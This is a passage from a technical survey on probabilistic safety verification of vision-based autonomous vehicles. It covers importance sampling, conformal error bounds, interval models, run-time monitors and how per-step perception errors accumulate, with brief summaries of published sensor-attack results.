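Even when the surrogate includes the failures, ordinary simulation may never produce one. Importance sampling makes failures more common in simulation and weights the runs to correct for this. In the independent version of the opening example, the program could simulate a detector that misses 80% of frames instead of 10%. Five misses then occur in 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of runs. Each such run gets the weight (0.1 / 0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.00003, which is its probability under the original detector divided by its probability under the artificial one. Multiplying the 33% by this weight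 gives 0.00001, the correct probability of five misses. With 100 runs the typical error is about 14%, and ordinary simulation would need about five million runs to match it.

In a real driving task, nobody knows in advance where to add the misses. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore adapt the artificial detector in stages:

1. Simulate 100 runs with a detector whose hit rate depends on the distance to the vehicle ahead. It starts out similar to the surrogate.
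2. Rank the runs by how close they came to violating the safety requirement, written in signal temporal logic, and keep the worst few percent.
3. Refit the artificial detector to make such runs more likely, giving more weight to runs that are plausible under the surrogate.
4. Repeat this ten times, then estimate the crash probability from 100 new runs.

In the test, two cars start 15 metres apart at 70 kilometres per hour. The front car brakes, and the rear car makes an emergency stop if it detects an obstacle within 10 metres. A gap below 2 metres counts as a crash.

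| Sampling method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| surrogate without changes | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| 50% misses everywhere, 100 runs | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| 50% misses everywhere, 1,000 runs | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| adaptive | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The adaptive method learned to leave detection almost unchanged at safe distances and to add misses only where braking mattered. The fixed 50% rate produced more crashes, but they happened in such improbable ways that they are of little use for estimating the real risk. The fixed-rate estimate from 100 runs had a standard error of only 18%, yet it was 33 orders of magnitude below the adaptive one. A small standard error therefore does not show that the sampler has found the most likely way to crash. The adaptive estimate had a standard error of 76%, and three different ways of ranking the runs gave estimates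 between 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Because the sampler explores the surrogate, it cannot find a region of failure that the surrogate has smoothed over. The figure of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ also depends on the detector's misses being independent, given the 14 inputs. If the detector overlooked the car ahead throughout one run in a million, the crash probability would be at least 10⁻⁶, or 200 million times the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy name a well-calibrated surrogate as their core assumption. The result is best read as evidence that the sampling works rather than as a measure of the crash rate.

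### States the data do not cover

Test images spread evenly over all states may mostly show situations that the vehicle never gets into. This does not bias a confusion matrix, which has a separate row for each true state, but a surrogate that fits one function to all the data is more easily biased. It becomes more accurate in the situations that most of the images show, and may become less accurate in the few states that the vehicle passes through before a crash.

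Data from normal driving have the opposite fault, because they contain the common states but not the ones the network's own errors lead to. In a hypothetical example, a detector misses 5% of vehicles at distances above 10 metres and 50% at 5 metres, where the vehicle ahead no longer fits in the image. Careful drivers never come that close at speed, so the recordings show only the 5% rate, and the surrogate extends it to 5 metres. If earlier misses bring the car to this distance and it needs a detection in one of the next two frames, it fails with probability 0.0025 in the model and 0.25 with the real detector.

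Replayed recordings cannot fill this gap. When Piazzoni and colleagues ran Apollo's perception on recorded scenes, its missed detections had no effect on where the car went next. Innes and Ramamoorthy also warn that simulated situations may differ greatly from the data their surrogate model was trained on.

The remedy is to run the loop with the real network, label the states that the vehicle reaches, refit the abstraction, and repeat until new runs stop reaching unfamiliar states. This brings back the work that the abstraction was meant to avoid. Three rounds of 100 runs with 100 frames each would add 30,000 images to the 42,350 that Joshi and colleagues rendered for their farm robot. On a real road, the most informative runs would also be the most dangerous, so the images have to come from a simulator. If the controller changes, the vehicle reaches new states and the analyst has to start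 again.

Reliability engineers describe expected use with an operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs a system will receive. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) combines such a profile with measurements of how easily small changes to an input cause a misclassification, which gives the probability of an error on a random input. For a perception network in a closed loop, the profile depends partly on the network's own errors, so nobody can specify it before the loop has run.

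### Deliberately chosen inputs

The perception abstraction α covers the conditions met in operation, but an attacker who alters what the sensors receive follows no operational profile. The attacker picks the condition after studying the system and can change it once the engineers have measured the new error rates.

Attacks can also act on something the model omits. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an attack that disrupts the timing between a car's sensors. Delaying the LiDAR data by one frame reduced object detection accuracy by up to 88.5%, and delaying the camera data by three frames reduced a measure of tracking accuracy by 73%. Every image and scan can be genuine, so error rates measured on correctly synchronised data do not reflect these losses in accuracy.

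The attacker can also choose how the errors vary over time. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), detections that alternated from frame to frame made the car repeatedly brake and accelerate in 52.4% of runs, and in 61.2% of runs where another vehicle cut in. This happened even when the individual errors were small.

One response is to assume a distribution over perturbations and compute the share that cause an error. Dong and colleagues prefer this share to a worst-case test because hardly any network withstands every perturbation and every application accepts some risk. The share is a reasonable measure of robustness to sensor noise or dirt on a lens, but it does not measure security. If one perturbation in a million causes an error, random noise will almost never produce it, but an attacker who can compute how the output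 responds to each pixel may find it quickly.

The other response is to treat the attack as a choice with no assigned probability and limit how much the attacker can do. In the independent version of the opening example, if an attacker can suppress three of the five frames, a crash requires only two natural misses, so its probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.01. If the attacker can suppress all five, the crash is certain. This calculation shows how many corrupted frames the car can tolerate. The analyst would also need the probability of an attack to calculate an overall crash probability, and test images don't provide it.

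## Checking and bounding the gap between model and network

An analyst can test an abstraction only against data that were not used to build it. The conclusions the analyst can draw depend on whether the data are single images, whole runs or recordings from a new environment.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a surrogate's errors on held-out data into an error bound for the next input. Suppose a surrogate predicts the position a network will report, and the analyst has 99 fresh test images.

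1. For each image, compute the distance between the surrogate's prediction and the network's estimate.
2. Sort the 99 distances from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 95th, say 0.8 metres.

For the next image, the distance is at most 0.8 metres with probability at least 0.95. The new distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the 95th of the old ones only if it takes one of the last five. In general, with n samples and a permitted error probability ε, the bound is the distance at rank (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. If that rank is higher than n, there is no finite bound. A 95% bound therefore needs at least 19 samples, and a 99.9% bound at least 999.

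The samples must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent images taken under the same conditions satisfy this. The errors can have any distribution, and the bound holds even if the surrogate is poor, though it will then be wide.

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn. For about 44% of sets of 99 images, the bound covers less than 95% of future images. Using the 98th distance instead of the 95th gives the analyst 96% confidence that the bound from a particular set covers at least 95%.

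The 95% is also an average over states, so if one image in twenty shows a runway crossing, the bound can be wrong at every crossing.

### Surrogates with a probabilistic error bound

Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, apply this method to a complete system. Their surrogate takes the parameters θ of a run, such as the starting position and speed, and predicts the run's robustness value for a requirement in signal temporal logic. They call μ a (δ, ε)-probabilistic surrogate if

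P(|ρ(θ) − μ(θ)| ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ρ(θ) is the true robustness value and θ follows a distribution chosen by the user. To find δ, they simulate a number of runs, fit μ to half of them and apply conformal prediction to the other half.

A region of parameters counts as safe if the lowest value of μ in it is greater than δ, because the true robustness is then positive with probability at least 1 − ε. It counts as unsafe if the highest value is below −δ. Otherwise, the program splits the region and repeats the procedure on the parts. A very small region that remains undecided counts as unsafe if the program finds a failing run in it.

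| System and requirement | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underpowered car reaches a hilltop in time | 88.7% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Lane keeping: heading error stays small | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Lane keeping: car settles near the centre | 77.2% | 22.0% | 0.8% |
| F-16: level flight without a stall | 67.2% | 32.8% | 0% |
| F-16: pull-up within the pitch-rate limit | 43.5% | 56.1% | 0.4% |
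| F-16: automatic ground-collision avoidance | 3.9% | 96.1% | 0% |
| Blood glucose, two meals, strict limit | 45.5% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Blood glucose, two to five meals, looser limit | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of the parameter space, and the confidence level is 95% throughout. The lane-keeping controller is a neural network. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the labels match dense sampling less well for ground-collision avoidance than for the other cases, because safe and unsafe starts alternate and the method errs towards "unsafe".

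The glucose results do not have the stated guarantee. They use ten simulations per region, which leaves five for calibration. A 95% level requires the sample of rank 6 (6 × 0.95, rounded up), but there are only five samples, which can support a level of at most 5/6, or 83%. With five meals, the method labels the whole space safe, while dense sampling found 6.6% of it unsafe.

The other cases use 100 simulations per region, which is enough for one region fixed in advance. But the program tests hundreds of regions (the final map for the hill-climbing car alone has 364) and labels a region safe when δ is small. This favours regions whose calibration runs happened to have small errors, so the true coverage in regions labelled safe may be below 95%.

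### Error bounds that depend on the state

An error bound that holds with 95% probability for each image can still fail somewhere in a run of hundreds of images. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) therefore calibrate on whole runs. They divide the states into M regions and record the network's largest error in each region during each run. The bound for a region is the conformal quantile of these maxima at level 1 − α/M, where α is the permitted error probability for the whole run. By the union bound, all errors in a new run stay within their bounds with probability at least 1 − α. Each run contributes only one maximum per region, so the errors within a run can depend on each other in any way.

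A verification tool then computes every state the vehicle could reach with errors within the bounds. If none of these states is unsafe, the vehicle is safe with probability at least 1 − α.

The test system is the mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car must roll back up one hill to gain the momentum to climb another. A network estimates the car's position from an image, and the controller receives the true speed. Waite and colleagues used 2,000 calibration runs of up to 90 steps, 500 to choose the regions and 1,500 to compute the bounds. With seven regions and α = 0.05, the bound for each region is the 1,491st smallest of 1,500 maxima. A separate conformal bound for each of the 90 steps, combined in the same way, would need at least 1,799 runs to be finite.

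The table gives the width of the largest reachable set on a track 1.8 units long. The last row shows an earlier method that varies the bound with time instead of position.

| Error bound | Largest reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 | 9,745 s |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |
| Varies with time | 0.225 | 1,044 s |

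The largest set is half as big with the optimised regions as with the time-based method, but the computation takes five times as long. The search for these regions gives more weight to early steps because the tool carries early errors through the rest of the run. Calculations take longer with more regions because, when a set overlaps two regions, the tool must track it separately under each bound.

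Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) later tuned the time-based method better in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, reducing its largest set to 0.177. The advantage of the seven regions therefore falls from a half to about a third. All errors stayed within the state-dependent bounds in 95.2% of 2,000 test runs, and within the time-based bounds in 94.2%. Geng and colleagues also report smaller sets for a model race car with LiDAR.

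The training data contained no blurred images, but the calibration runs did. The guarantee therefore covers that blur but no other change in the images, and it applies only to the controller used in those runs.

### Checking the model in a new setting

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* addresses the case in which the vehicle moves to an environment other than the one where the analyst collected the data. The method has three steps:

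1. **Build an interval model.** Divide the true states and the estimates into bins, and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of each estimate in each state. Together with the controller and the dynamics, this gives an interval MDP.
2. **Verify it.** Use a model checker to find the lowest probability, 1 − β, that the system meets its requirement.
3. **Validate it.** Collect data in the new environment and compute the probability, 1 − γ, that its error rates lie within the intervals.

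The third step uses Bayesian inference to represent uncertainty about the new error rates as a probability distribution. For each state, the analyst starts with a count of one for every possible estimate and adds the counts from the new data. These totals define a Dirichlet distribution over the possible sets of probabilities. A program draws many samples from this distribution and reports the share that fall within the intervals.

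The calculation is simple when the network has only two possible estimates. Suppose the original model allows a miss rate between 0.10 and 0.34. If the network misses 20 of 100 drifts in the new environment, the probability that its true miss rate lies in this range is above 0.99. The probability is about 0.38 with 35 misses and practically zero with 50.

The combined statement is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system in the new environment meets its requirement with probability at least 1 − β. Wider intervals raise the confidence because they are more likely to contain the new error rates, but they lower the safety bound because the model checker computes it from the worst error rates in the intervals.

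In the synthetic test, an agent must come within 2 units of a waypoint in 100 steps without touching a barrier. It knows its own position but sees the waypoint with random error. The model has 576 states, with 200 estimates per state. Its guaranteed probability of success is 0.69 from the far corner and 0.84 from a start near the waypoint. For the validation test, the guaranteed probability was 0.58, which is a valid bound but far below the true rate, as the agent succeeded in every recorded run in the original environment.

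The validation step distinguished the original environment from shifted ones. Four data sets from the original environment gave confidences between 0.65 and 0.78. Ten environments with a constant error added to the estimates all gave a confidence of zero, and the agent's success rate in them ranged from 0.025 to 0.505. These cases were easy to separate because even the smallest shift halved the success rate. The evaluation excluded smaller shifts because they could not be clearly labeled as inside or outside the model.

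The mountain-car model has 1,008 states with 100 images for each. It guarantees with probability 0.9991 that the car reaches the goal from two reported starts, both with the car already moving towards the goal at or near top speed. By the standard equations of motion, the car arrives from either start in about four steps even if it brakes all the way, so the network hardly affects the outcome. The result is little evidence of how the network handles the difficult part of the task, when the car has to roll back and change direction at the right moment.

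The reported confidence is also weaker than the theorem requires, because it is the median over the states, whereas the theorem requires all the error rates to lie within their intervals at once. If fog changes the error rates in 40% of states, the median may barely change, even if those are the states in which the vehicle crashes. Using the lowest confidence would be stricter but still not sufficient. If each of 576 states had a confidence of 0.99 and the posteriors were independent, the probability that all the error rates lie within their intervals would be 0.99^576 ≈ 0.003.

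The intervals in step 1 have a similar problem because the published algorithm divides the permitted error among the possible estimates within each state, but not among the states. At a 95% confidence level, up to 29 of the 576 states could be expected to have an interval that misses the true value.

### Which errors an abstraction must get right

An analyst can first calculate which network errors would be harmful and then measure how often they occur, rather than measuring the errors first and then calculating their effect. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives the weakest condition on the network's estimates that keeps the vehicle safe. "Weakest" means that a network is safe in this system if and only if it meets the condition.

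The calculation uses only a finite model of the controller and the vehicle:

1. Let the estimates take any value at every step, and mark the error states.
2. Work backwards. If the vehicle's own motion leads from a state to an error whatever the network reports next, mark that state as an error too.
3. Combine all the situations that are consistent with what an observer has seen so far. If any of them is an error, treat the combination as an error.
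4. Remove the errors. The remaining sequences of observations form the condition.

If the observer sees both the true state and the estimate, the result lists the acceptable estimates for each true state. In TaxiNet with three positions and three headings, an aircraft on the right that points right has to turn left, because going straight takes it off the taxiway and turning right exceeds the heading limit. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates: the correct one, "right, pointing straight" and "centre, pointing right". The other six cause an immediate failure. When the aircraft is in the centre and points straight ahead, no single estimate causes an immediate failure.

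These lists show where an abstraction needs to be accurate. If position and heading errors are independent, the published error rates imply that the network reports both correctly for only 31% of images of an aircraft that is on the right and points right, but gives an acceptable estimate for 74% of them. A model could merge the three acceptable estimates without changing any safety result, while an error in the remaining 26% would directly change the failure probability. The lists also cover mistakes that never occurred in the data. For example, the forbidden list includes reporting "centre, pointing right" for a centred aircraft that points left, a mistake with a count of zero in the TaxiNet matrix.

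If the observer sees only the estimates, the result can serve as a run-time monitor. For three positions, the model of the controller and the aircraft has 99 states and the monitor has seven. For 101 positions, the model has 92,709 states and the monitor has 301, and the calculation takes 82 seconds. Păsăreanu and colleagues confirmed with PRISM that the monitored aircraft never leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

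The monitor can be this small because the aircraft in the model starts from a known state and moves exactly as commanded, so the monitor can compute the true state from the commands. A real aircraft drifts, so a real monitor would have to account for a growing set of possible states and would reject more and more estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that in some systems no condition on the estimates alone is enough.

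The monitor also does not improve the network. It stops the aircraft exactly when the next command would cause a failure. If stopping is safe, the aircraft is then safely stopped instead of off the taxiway. Multiplying out the published probabilities gives a 0.08 chance of such a stop within two steps and 0.49 within ten. The probability approaches 1 on longer runs, more slowly for a more accurate network.

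### How errors per step add up

Even if the perception abstraction is close to the network in every state, the failure probability computed from it for a long run may be far from the true value. A standard argument bounds the difference.

The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If a network misses 3% of obstacles and its model misses 2%, the distance is 0.01. Let ε be the largest such distance between the network's estimates and the model's, over all true states and histories of earlier estimates.

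Now imagine running the real loop and the model side by side from the same starting state. If two distributions are at a distance of at most ε, it is possible to draw one estimate from each so that the two are equal with probability at least 1 − ε. As long as the estimates are equal, the controllers give the same commands and the vehicles stay in the same state. The probability that the estimates differ at least once in T steps is at most Tε by the union bound. If they never differ, either both runs fail or neither does. Therefore

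|P_real(failure within T steps) − P_model(failure within T steps)| ≤ Tε.

With a per-step error of ε = 0.001 and T = 100 steps, the failure probabilities differ by at most 0.1. This bound is too loose to show that fewer than one run in a hundred fails. The actual difference can be nearly this large. Suppose a certain mistake is always fatal, and the network makes it on one image in a thousand but the model never makes it. The model then gives a failure probability of zero, while the true value after 100 steps is 0.095.

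In most systems the vehicle can recover, and the bound is then very loose. In the three-state example from the opening section, suppose the model misses 20% of drifts and the network misses 30%. Then ε is 0.1 and the bound for ten steps is 1, which is uninformative. The actual failure probabilities are 0.156 and 0.227. A better bound multiplies the distance in each state by the model's expected number of visits to that state. The expected number of visits to the drifting state over ten steps is 0.78, so the difference is at most 0.78 × 0.1 = 0.078, close to the true difference of 0.071. An analyst with a limited number of test images should therefore use them on states that the vehicle visits often and in which errors lead to failure.

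The definition of ε covers any history, and this requirement is hard to satisfy. In the low-sun example from the previous section, a model with independent misses matches the average miss rate exactly. But after several misses in a row, the real probability of another miss is close to 0.9, compared with 0.1 in the model. The distance is then about 0.8, so the bound is useless after two steps.

Even when images are independent, a small ε requires a lot of data. Measuring a 10% miss rate to within 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 350,000 images for a single state.

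### Running the real network in the loop

The alternative is to run the vehicle with the real network and count failures. This test includes everything the abstraction may have left out, such as errors that persist across time steps and the states that the network's own mistakes lead to. It also measures failures per run directly, so they don't have to be calculated from errors per step.

Testing on real runs can refute an abstraction more easily than confirm it. Suppose the model gives a failure probability of 0.01 per run. If 12 of 300 real runs fail, the 95% interval for the failure probability is about 0.02 to 0.07, and the model is wrong for these conditions. If none fails, the upper limit is 0.012, so the result is compatible with the model, but also with a failure probability of one in a million.

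A count of closed-loop failures does not show what is wrong with the model, but checks on single images can locate a fault in a particular state. If the model passes the image checks but the failure count does not match its prediction, the likely causes are errors that depend on each other or states missing from the test images.
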